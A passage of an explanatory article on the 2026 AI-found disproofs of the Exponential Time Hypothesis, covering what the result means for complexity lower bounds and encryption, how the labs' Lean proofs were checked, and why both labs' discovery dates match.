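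These figures can't be used to rank the two labs' algorithms, because they measure different things. Szeider's number, 2^131,071 or about 10^39,500, marks where OpenAI's algorithm starts doing something other than exhaustive search, and the algorithm may still be slower than exhaustive search well beyond that point. The numbers for Claude's algorithm, one smaller than Szeider's (10^10,000 variables) and one larger (2^275,616 clauses), mark where a proved upper limit on its running time drops below 2^n, and an algorithm can run faster than its proved limit.

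Majdoddin attempted a like-for-like comparison using formulas with m = n. He estimates that the algorithm in OpenAI's Appendix D overtakes the best known algorithms at about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses, compared with 2^33,858 for Claude's algorithm as written. With improvements that he considers justified but has not proved, OpenAI's figure falls to about 2^370,000. He also set aside a condition in OpenAI's text that Tulsyan reads as a requirement of the proof. If Tulsyan is right, the logarithm of the crossover is at least 2^85. These estimates vary so much that they are better evidence of how tightly each paper controls its constants than of which method is better.

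### Lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH

ETH and SETH are both false, so it is again an open question whether a problem is as hard as a lower bound based on them implied, unless another argument settles it.

On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow lists three lower bounds for the clique problem that followed from ETH. Finding the largest clique in a graph with n points would need 2^(cn) time for some positive c. In a graph with m lines, it would need 2^(c√m) time. No algorithm could find a clique of a given size k in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time, for any computable function f.

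The first two are now false. Finding the largest clique is one of the problems that Impagliazzo and colleagues linked to 3-SAT, so it has an algorithm that is subexponential in n. The second is false because an algorithm can repeatedly take the point with the fewest remaining neighbours, search for the largest clique containing it, and delete it. With m lines, such a point has fewer than √(2m) neighbours, so each search takes 2^(o(√m)) time.

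The third bound may still be true, because the disproof does not give an algorithm that violates it. Molter derives running-time lower bounds from a weaker assumption, which the disproof does not refute. This assumption is essentially that no algorithm finds k-cliques in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of n.

SETH also supported bounds on much faster algorithms, such as those for the orthogonal vectors problem. This problem asks for two lists, out of n lists of zeros and ones, that never both have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. Under SETH, no algorithm could solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any positive ε when the lists' length grows faster than log n.

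The argument converts a formula into lists of 0s and 1s. It splits the variables into two halves and makes one list for each setting of each half. Each list has a position for every clause, with a 0 if the setting satisfies that clause and a 1 if it does not. In the five-clause formula used to introduce 3-SAT, setting a and b to true gives 00110, because clauses 3 and 4 still depend on c or d. Setting c and d to false gives 11000. No position has a 1 in both lists, so the two settings together satisfy the formula. Setting c to false and d to true gives 10010. This list and 00110 both have a 1 at clause 4, so that pair of settings leaves clause 4 unsatisfied.

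A formula with n variables produces about 2^(n/2) lists in each half. Comparing all pairs takes about 2^n steps, so an algorithm that improved on quadratic time by a fixed power would also solve k-SAT faster than SETH allowed. Now that k-SAT has a faster algorithm, this argument no longer rules out such an improvement. But the conversion only turns formulas into lists, so the new algorithm does not help find orthogonal vectors, and comparing all pairs may still be close to optimal.

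Part of that bound can also rest on the version of SETH for formulas with clauses of any length. Brunner and colleagues point out that nobody has refuted this version. The same conversion works for these formulas, but without a suitable sparsification lemma the number of clauses can be much larger than n, so the conversion covers only longer lists.

In at least one case, researchers have already replaced an ETH-based lower bound with an algorithm. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate cliques. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could do this in time 2^(o(k)) multiplied by a polynomial, but a later result ruled this out under ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that such an algorithm exists. Besides the disproof of ETH, the proof needed a new way of using 3-SAT to solve the problem,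 because the usual kind of transfer requires formulas of size proportional to k.

### Keeping most of the bounds with a weaker assumption

Brunner and colleagues recover many of the old bounds, in slightly weaker form, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any positive ε. The 2026 algorithms are far from violating the hypothesis. At n = 10^10,000 with C = 1, their exponent is about 0.08n, which is still more than n^0.999.

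The method keeps track of how much a reduction enlarges its input. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size at most s^b. Then, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves instances of size N in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) time. If one did, substituting s^b for N would give a 3-SAT algorithm with exponent s^(1−bε), which the hypothesis forbids. Applied to known reductions, this rules out the following running times, leaving aside polynomial factors:

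| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover on n points | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Travelling Salesman on n points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The last problem has k rows of k points and asks for a clique with one point from each row. Trying every choice takes 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that this was essentially optimal. The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot be used to distinguish k log k from k, so it would not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^(O(k)) steps. Szeider has proposed adopting the old lower bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

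Brunner and colleagues contrast their result with a WIRED headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Their table supports them, since most entries lose only an arbitrarily small amount in the exponent. However, the Satisfiability Hypothesis is still a conjecture. One reason to believe it is that nobody has found a much faster algorithm, but that was also a reason to believe ETH. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails.

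### Simulating machines that guess

The disproof also matters for problems that don't resemble 3-SAT, because the faster simulation of nondeterministic machines that Subercaseaux noticed applies to every problem such a machine can solve.

The new simulation's exponent depends on the machine's running time, which can be much longer than the list of guesses. Suppose a problem has n unknown bits and a machine needs n² steps to check them. The simulation's exponent is then roughly n² divided by a slowly growing factor. Trying every setting of the bits has an exponent of only n, so it remains much faster for this problem.

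### Why Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman do not get faster

The same difficulty arises when someone translates another problem into 3-SAT. The running time depends on N, the number of variables in the formula, rather than on n, the number of unknowns in the original problem. With C = 1, the exponent stays below n only if N is less than about n · √(log n)/log log n. At n = 2^10,000, this limit is about 7.5n.

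Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best known algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) time. If the numbers are about n bits long, a standard translation into 3-SAT uses about n² variables, because it has to represent the running total after each number. For 100 numbers of 100 bits, that is about 10,000 variables, while the existing method takes about 2^50 steps.

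Travelling Salesman is the problem of finding the shortest route through n cities, and it takes roughly 2^n time. Its formula is smaller but still too large. A route is a list of n cities, and naming each one takes log n bits, so the formula needs about n log n variables for the list alone, before encoding distances. At n = 2^10,000, that is 10,000 variables per city, while the algorithm allows only about 7.5.

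*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the same obstacle for several graph problems in which the chosen points must be connected. A natural formula checks this by recording each point's parent in a tree, which again takes about n log n variables. Vertex Cover has no such requirement and needs only one yes-or-no variable per point, so a subexponential algorithm for it does follow. These obstacles apply to known translations, and a more compact translation could remove them for a particular problem.

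The disproof also did not refute every related hypothesis. Under the Hyperclique Hypothesis, finding a clique of size k in a hypergraph, where each edge joins three or more points, takes about n^k time. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted it with a separate algebraic algorithm, also found largely by AI. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that the ETH result also does not cover Max-k-SAT with an unlimited number of clauses.

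### P versus NP, and encryption

Proving P = NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is at most a constant times log n. For a million variables, a running time of n^10 is about 2^199, while the new bound is about 2^967,000 even with C = 1.

Fortnow explains that even subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, a weaker result than P = NP, would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) time. Converting a problem in NP to 3-SAT can produce a formula with n², n³ or any other fixed power of n variables, and the exponent would have to stay small for all of them. An exponent close to n is too large, because it becomes close to n² when the formula has n² variables.

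Encryption is safe from these algorithms for a more practical reason. Someone who has a message and its encrypted form can write a 3-SAT formula whose solution is the key. The AES cipher with a 128-bit key transforms each 128-bit block in ten rounds, so recording the block after every round takes 1,280 variables. At that size, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search over the formula, and the bound for Claude's algorithm is no better than the bound for exhaustive search. Trying all 2^128 keys would be far quicker, and even that is infeasible.

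RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, and engineers already choose key lengths with them in mind.

In theory, the disproof limits how hard some cryptographic functions can be to invert. If a circuit with a number of gates proportional to n computes a function, inverting that function cannot require 2^(cn) steps, because the circuit can be converted into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is also proportional to n. A design that relied on that level of difficulty would eventually need longer keys than its designers expected, though only at sizes that no computer could handle.

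## Checking the proofs by machine and by hand

Lean has accepted both labs' proofs, so readers can know that the theorems in the two Lean files hold without following the octonions or the interpolation. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software. People still have to read the definitions, which for ETH include the definition of a computer.

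On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard proposed four tests for AI-written Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: the Lean statement must mean the same as the written theorem, the files must compile, they must prove that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. The ETH disproof needs one more test because ETH is about running time, which depends on what a computer can do in a single step.

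| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Build the Lean files | A step that does not follow, or a missing file |
| List the axioms | An extra assumption, or a gap marked "sorry" |
| Replay the proof in a second checker | A bug or trick that gets a false step past Lean |
| Read the formal statement | A definition that makes the theorem trivial |
| Compare the statement with the paper | A theorem that is true but weaker than the one in the paper |
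| Compare the machine models | A "step" that does more work than a real computer could |

### What a computer can check

Building the files means running Lean over all of them, which can take a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and he got it to compile only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

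The version of Lean also matters. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 Lean files behind one website's machine-checked results. Nobody had edited the files, but under the newest release two no longer compiled, and Lean listed an additional axiom for eight theorems in the others. Anyone repeating a lab's check should start with the release the lab used.

That additional axiom was harmless because it was one of Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians routinely accept. The three let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, treat related objects as a single object, and pick an element from any collection that has one. Listing the axioms would reveal if an author had, for example, assumed that the 3-SAT algorithm always finishes in time without proving it.

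In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows which checks catch which flaws. He wrote seven small Lean files that all build successfully. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six flawed files. Another avoids Lean's kernel during the build, so only replaying the proof through the kernel reveals the problem. The last three pass every automated check, including a separate kernel written in another programming language, because the fault lies in their definitions or types. For instance, if a file defines "5" to mean four, its theorem 2 + 2 = 5 is correct but only states that 2 + 2 is four.

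Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), says in *Lean* that the kernel is small and users can export proofs for other programs to check, which makes replaying possible. Replaying is a useful precaution because Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept a false proof. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that volunteers have replayed both labs' ETH proofs under independent checkers. ETH could still be true only if the same kind of failure affected several programs and two proofs with different central ideas.

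### Errors that only a reader can find

Buzzard's example of a misstated theorem that looks right at first glance is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile. Trying to prove a theorem therefore tends to reveal a mistake that makes it false.

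Buzzard relies on this reasoning for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. He considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition of one group would probably make the whole list wrong.

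The same reasoning is much less reassuring about ETH, because the mistakes to worry about there make the theorem easier to prove. A disproof of ETH needs one program that works quickly for every formula. One mistake would be to swap "there is a program" and "for every formula" in the formal statement, so that each formula could have its own program. The statement would then be trivially true, because each program could just print the answer for its formula, such as "6" for the five-clause formula used to introduce 3-SAT.

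Another danger is the way the file represents formulas. OpenAI's Lean theorem makes the standard allowance for a running time of 2^(o(n)) times a polynomial in the input length. But if the format padded every formula with 2^n blank symbols, exhaustive search would also run in polynomial time. Popular AI notes that the theorem concerns "canonically encoded" formulas, meaning each has a prescribed written form. A reader has to confirm that this form has a reasonable length.

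For some famous theorems, a machine can do most of this comparison because people have already agreed on a formal statement. Anthropic says that in its Fermat project people wrote the one-line goal, and Claude agents wrote and proved everything else. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a comparator then confirmed that the finished theorem matched Mathlib's statement. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with about 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities still took only one day to certify that the code proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For ETH, Anthropic instead gave readers a short file to compare with its paper by eye.

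### What the formal machine can do in one step

According to Novaknown, both labs' Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, but their papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. This difference would be serious if the theoretical machine could do too much in one step.

Suppose a machine can multiply whole numbers of any length in a single step. Starting with 2 and squaring 100 times gives a number with about 10^30 binary digits, enough for one digit for every setting of 100 variables. A single addition could then change all those digits at once. A fast 3-SAT algorithm for such a machine would have no bearing on ETH.

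A machine that does too little in one step poses no such problem, since an ordinary computer could run the same algorithm at least as efficiently. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's formalisation also limits how much tape its machine uses. On a conventional tape machine, each step reads and writes only one symbol per tape, which leaves little room to hide extra work.

The standard models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If a translation squared the number of steps, 2^(n/√log n) would become 2^(2n/√log n), which is still subexponential. The difference between the machines could therefore change the constants in the labs' bounds, but ETH would still be false. By contrast, an algorithm that took 2^(0.2n) steps would take 2^(0.4n) after the same translation and would no longer beat the best earlier 3-SAT algorithm.

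Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator who discloses that he wrote his tools with Claude, pointed out on 26 October that the labs had argued the step between the two models only informally. On 6 November he reported machine checks that link the two models for both proofs, and a checked running time for the ordinary-computer model. Alkan dates the work by outside researchers to 2–5 November.

Toledo's records also list what he left unfinished. Parts of the link are still in prose. The proofs he checked are modified copies of the labs' files, so a careful reader has to check that the changes did not affect the theorems. Claude agents wrote the link, and an AI reviewer approved the supporting library, which Toledo says does not amount to human approval. He describes the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one as "a reading, not a theorem".

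A reader can make that judgement more reliable by testing the formal machine. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) includes a Lean model of some simple computers designed by Kenichi Morita, who distributes test runs with their step counts. The Lean model matches every count but one, which was published as 1,073 but which the model computes as 1,173. A second machine that should take the same number of steps also takes 1,173, so the published figure is almost certainly a misprint. Running a few short programs on the ETH machines and counting the steps by hand would be a similar test.

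### Anthropic's proof and its AI reviewers

Anthropic disclosed the main weakness in its own checking. It says in the README that no machine checks whether the Lean file means the same as the paper, and in the paper that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Novaknown described the proof in its headline as "checked by copies of the same AI", which blurs the difference between checking a proof and checking what it proves.

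The kernel checks the steps inside the proof the same way whether Claude or a professor wrote them. It would have rejected a bad step even if the AI reviewers had approved it.

Comparing the Lean statement with the paper takes judgement, and instances of the same model are likely to misunderstand the same things because they have the same training. If one instance misread the paper's definition of running time when writing the Lean version, another could easily misread it in the same way and approve the result. Review by another instance is still useful for finding careless errors, such as a missing condition. A person or an unrelated model would be better at catching misunderstandings.

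Totó Busnello reports that he read both labs' formal statements by hand, though he did not compare them with the papers. His reading is still useful, because a reader can judge whether ETH is false by comparing the formal statement directly with the hypothesis as Impagliazzo and Paturi published it. The comparison with Anthropic's paper is needed to establish whether Lean checked the paper's exact theorem, including its dependence on n and k.

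Anthropic also says that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed proof, and that this comparison was not checked mechanically. A paper can be wrong even if its Lean proof is correct, because whoever translates the argument into Lean can fix a faulty step without recording the change. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations did not match the written proof it accompanied. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so a faithful translation cannot be guaranteed in general.

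If Anthropic's paper contains an undetected mistake of this kind, ETH is still false, but the mistake could mislead people who build on individual parts of the argument. Strassle and Subercaseaux, for example, used Lemma 8 in their simulation of machines that guess. Majdoddin's detailed reworking of the recursion is some evidence that the printed argument is sound, but he wrote it with two Claude models, so his reworking has the same problem to a lesser degree.

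### OpenAI's slightly weaker theorem

A Lean file often proves less than the text around it claims. In the test of 26 files, the website's pages overstated the results in 13 places. Buzzard counted 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's large release of early October and found that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never said that the code covered more.

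The gap for ETH is much smaller. OpenAI's paper gives the exponent as n log log n/√log n, up to a constant factor, and the Lean theorem gives it as n(log log n)²/√log n. The second version still disproves ETH because the exponent divided by n tends to 0. If L is log log n, with logarithms to base 2, then √log n is 2^(L/2), so dividing by n gives L/2^(L/2) for the paper and L²/2^(L/2) for the Lean theorem, up to a constant factor. Whenever L increases by 2, the denominator doubles, while L² grows by a smaller and smaller percentage.

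| L = log log n | Paper: L/2^(L/2) | Lean: L²/2^(L/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.0059 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.00049 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 0.000038 | 0.0015 |

Both columns tend to zero, even when multiplied by a constant. Suppose the hidden constant is 1,000. To rule out the possibility that 3-SAT needs 2^(0.001n) steps, the Lean ratio must then fall below one in a million, which it does by L = 64 and for all larger values. The same calculation works for any other pair of constants.

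The Lean theorem's extra polynomial factor does not make the theorem consistent with ETH either. Molter includes the same factor in the original hypothesis, so a running time like OpenAI's contradicts ETH.

Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement on 27 October, the day after the announcement. In the note that also gives his size thresholds, he concludes that it correctly states the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not judge the proof, which Lean had already checked. Novaknown correctly complains that OpenAI names nobody who compared its Lean statement with its paper, but overlooks this outside reading by a specialist. Together, Szeider's reading and Lean's check are strong evidence that ETH is false, and they do not depend on anything Anthropic released.

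The sharper bound in OpenAI's paper still rests on the written argument. OpenAI's Lean theorem has the same exponent as its main-text algorithm, which suggests that the formalisation leaves out the tensor network in Appendix D. According to Novaknown's comparison of the two releases, Anthropic's Lean proof covers its own main theorem, which has the sharper exponent. Lean has therefore checked that an algorithm this fast exists, but not that OpenAI's algorithm is as fast.

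### The review by three complexity theorists

Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, whom OpenAI had brought in before the announcement, opened a public examination of the result on 26 October. They said that their involvement did not certify it. This was accurate at the time, because the examination had just begun and outside researchers had barely seen the papers.

In an interview with Science that Alkan quoted on 7 November, Impagliazzo called the result a shock and said that for him it was "not 100% certain". He said most researchers had expected stricter hypotheses to fail before ETH. For example, a faster algorithm for formulas with very long clauses could have disproved SETH while leaving ETH intact.

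Fortnow was more confident than the reviewers. On 28 October he wrote on Computational Complexity that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast", although he had not verified the proof himself. He was advising researchers on whether to keep relying on ETH, and the Lean proof and early follow-up papers were good enough evidence for that. The reviewers had agreed to examine a particular argument, and their names would influence people who never read it, so it made sense for them to withhold a verdict until they had checked it.

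The evidence grew stronger after both statements. Toledo reported his link between the machine models on 6 November, and by 28 November Mazor and Pass had written their short elementary proof, which people can check without Lean. Other researchers were already treating ETH as refuted. Majdoddin begins his October paper by stating that two papers refuted it, and Brunner and colleagues spent November working out which hypothesis should replace it.

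Novaknown still reported on 28 November that no person had confirmed either proof, and compared the situation to László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. That algorithm stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error. The comparison is a good reason to read the ETH papers carefully, but no proof assistant had checked Babai's proof. Lean is designed to find invalid steps of the sort experts can miss for a year. A comparable error in the ETH work would have to be in the definitions, which are far shorter than the proofs.

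According to Alkan, the reviewers still had to agree on 7 November that the formal definitions match the textbook version of ETH, and to check OpenAI's sharper bound. Szeider's and Busnello's readings have already covered much of the first task. The sharper bound affects how fast OpenAI's algorithm is, but ETH fails even if that bound is wrong.

They also have to help other researchers understand the arguments, which Lean cannot do. sunshowers (2026) points out in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that mathematicians have traditionally established that a theorem is true by understanding its proof, and that formal systems make it possible to do one without the other. A complexity theorist can now accept that ETH is false without knowing why. But to adapt either method to another problem, someone has to understand the method well enough to recognise which parts are essential.

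By 28 November the three reviewers had not published a report or set a date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking other researchers what form it should take. Science reported that a conference might follow in 2027, possibly in person.

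## Judging what the two disproofs show about the labs' models

OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in San Francisco, and their models reportedly both found their algorithms on 16 October. The shared publication day is easy to explain, but the shared discovery date is harder to explain. The explanation matters because the results are much better evidence of what such systems can do if the two models reached them separately than if one worked from a hint.

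### The publication day and the discovery date

Anthropic could choose when to publish. After OpenAI's announcement, each day of delay would have made a second disproof look more like a follow-up, so a lab with a finished proof had a strong reason to post it that evening. Anthropic's proof seems to have been finished or nearly finished before the announcement. The release contained a different algorithm, a paper with 92 references and a complete Lean proof, which would be an extraordinary amount to produce in seven and a half hours.

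Neither lab could choose its discovery date in that way, although each decided when to start. Suppose that each model was equally likely to succeed on any day in a 30-day window, independently of the other. Whichever day the first model succeeds, the second has one chance in 30 of matching it, so the probability of a match is 1/30, or 3.3%. The answer depends heavily on the length of the window:

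| Window | Same day | Same day or one day apart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14.3% | 38.8% |
| 20 days | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| 30 days | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 365 days | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The last column allows for a one-day error in the dates. A 30-day window contains 900 pairs of dates, of which 30 match and 58 are one day apart. This column is fairer for ETH because OpenAI's date comes from secondary sources and could easily be off by a day.

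A window of about 20 days is reasonable because ETH was not among the results OpenAI released on 6 October, and the company dated its ETH paper 25 October. Someone who thinks either model could have solved the problem at any time in 2026 would choose a much longer window and find the same-day match far more surprising.

These figures also treat ETH as the only problem on which the dates could have matched. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release, and the model solved or advanced 372 of them. Anthropic has not said which problems it tried. But if its model had the same success rate on the same list, and the two models' successes were unrelated, both would succeed on about 35 problems. With 35 pairs of dates in a 30-day window, the chance that at least one pair matches is about 69%. Most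 such matches would go unnoticed. If only three of the shared problems were famous enough for anyone to compare the dates, the chance of a noticed match would be about 10%.

### Four explanations for the shared date

If the timing were due to chance alone, the labs would have started their runs for unrelated reasons, and the gaps between their solutions to other shared problems would vary widely. Chance is a good explanation for why the two disproofs came on the same day rather than a few days apart, but a poor one for why they came in the same month. ETH had stood for 27 years, so something must have changed by October 2026 that let both labs disprove it.

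The most likely change is in the models. If both labs had reached a similar level of ability at about the same time, they should have produced other major results close together on similar problems, and they did. In his blog post *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) describes an example from three weeks earlier. On 5 October, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster algorithms for two standard problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. One problem, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The other asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, which refuted roughly 50-year-old conjectures that no algorithm could improve on n² and n³ by a fixed power of n. OpenAI released its 372 results the next day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which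 concerns how well algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem.

Models of similar strength would also have to be working on the same problem, but ETH was an obvious choice. Leech and colleagues mention a public list of 500 leading open problems, ranked by AI systems, and count 90 of them among OpenAI's October results. A lab that worked through famous conjectures in this way would probably have reached ETH without outside prompting. It would also have reached the same answer, because a proof of ETH would have proved that P and NP differ. P versus NP was missing from OpenAI's October results, "surely not for lack of trying" in Aaronson's words. A model that could not settle that question could resolve ETH only by finding a fast algorithm.

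Recent literature could have put the proof within reach of both models. If so, both proofs should use a new step from the same recent paper. Anthropic cites recent work on tensors, including a 2024 paper by Björklund and Kaski showing that two conjectures, one about tensor rank and the other about a covering problem, cannot both be true. It also cites a 2026 paper by Brand, Curticapean and colleagues on tensors with many indices. Curticapean also developed the block interpolation that Dias and Lima compare with OpenAI's method, so the research communities behind the two proofs overlap more than the proofs do.

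This does not amount to a common source. Claude's recursion does not require a bound on asymptotic rank, and what it does require, such as the algebra of the octonions and methods for merging tensor networks, had been published years earlier. Most of the ingredients in OpenAI's proof are older still. The reference list also may not reflect what the model used, because Anthropic's researchers and Claude had up to ten days after the discovery to add to it. The literature probably made both proofs easier to find, but it does not explain why the models found them in the same month.

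The remaining possibility is that information passed between the labs. If a proof had leaked, its central idea would normally appear in the second paper, but the two papers have different central ideas. A rumour would leave much less trace. A lab that heard only that ETH had been disproved would know that the problem was within reach and that the answer was an algorithm. Both facts would be valuable, and its model could then find its own proof. To rule this out, the labs would have to publish records of when and why each started its run.

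Anthropic calls the two discoveries independent and concurrent. Самойлова reported the same on 27 October, but a news item written so soon probably had no sources beyond the labs' own accounts. There is no public evidence of a leak in either direction apart from the matching dates, which are only weak evidence. Suppose a rumour would lead the second lab to its proof on any of seven equally likely days, beginning with the day of the first discovery. The probability of a same-day match is then 1/7, compared with 1/30 if the dates are unrelated, so the match raises the odds of a rumour by a factor of about four. Someone who had put the probability of a rumour at 5% should raise it to about 18%. If labs usually need longer than a week to act on a rumour, the match is even weaker evidence.

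Similar models working on the same famous problem, with chance accounting for the exact day, is the best explanation on this evidence.

### Two cryptography papers in July 2026

Three earlier cases show how results of this kind can coincide. In the clearest, which Hall describes in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, two groups submitted papers three hours apart on the same problem in quantum cryptography. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which aims to encrypt a message so that nobody who intercepts it can split it into two versions that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions, and both papers gave an efficient scheme that needed no such assumptions.

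Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had both heard the question at a research institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and each took it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran it inside a system built at UCLA to help models propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas.

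The common cause is clear here. The groups had the same question and the same new model, and Ragavan had failed to solve the problem without that model a couple of years earlier. The papers may have been submitted within hours of each other partly by choice. Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who was in a meeting with his adviser, Ananth, and heard about the other proof there. Lin told Ragavan, and both papers were submitted that day. A researcher who has just learned of a rival proof has a good reason to submit at once, much as Anthropic did in October.

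Nobody has identified an equivalent of the Berkeley talk for ETH, but the conjecture is so well known that one was hardly necessary. The July case also suggests that the release of a capable model can determine when people who have no contact with each other make discoveries. Ananth told Hall that researchers who hear of an open problem now tend to check first whether GPT can solve it.

### Claude Mythos and the unit distance problem

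In the second case, OpenAI clearly came first. In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number was at most n^(1+o(1)), barely more than proportional to n, and an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who called the disproof "an outstanding achievement" and found the answer surprising.

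Anthropic employees then reported that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to several isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Mythos. After the copies developed possible approaches, one copy summarised them and sent the summary to others, which continued independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. The Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called the result a "cute, simple proof", while the mathematician Daniel Litt judged it "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

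Anthropic's staff knew before they started that the conjecture was false, which made this an easier test than ETH. If the reported dates are right, neither lab had that advantage in October, at least not from a published result.

The unit distance case also makes it harder to infer much about the models from the differences between the two ETH proofs. If one model can find several proofs of the same theorem over many runs, then OpenAI's model might have found a proof using octonions on another run, and Claude might have found one using interpolation. The different methods are good evidence that neither lab copied the other's proof, but weak evidence that the two models approach mathematics in characteristically different ways.

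### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The September dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations is the main reason to take the possibility of a rumour seriously. On the evening of 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had shown that the Euler equations, related equations for fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning the predicted speed becomes infinite. The next day OpenAI announced that its model had shown the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, solving one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

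Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the previous week and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company's. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said, adding that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means.

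Howlett found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Bubeck said the model had developed the proof over the weekend, and Buckmaster says the news had reached OpenAI before then. But the method, known as forcing, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so both teams could have taken it from the same earlier work. The similarity is therefore much weaker evidence of copying than it would be if one of the teams had invented the method.

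OpenAI acknowledged that it began the effort on 1 September after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and added, "We were curious if ours could do it too." With both approaches now public, he said they appeared to be different. That fits Bubeck's account of the Euler problem better than Howlett's account of Navier–Stokes.

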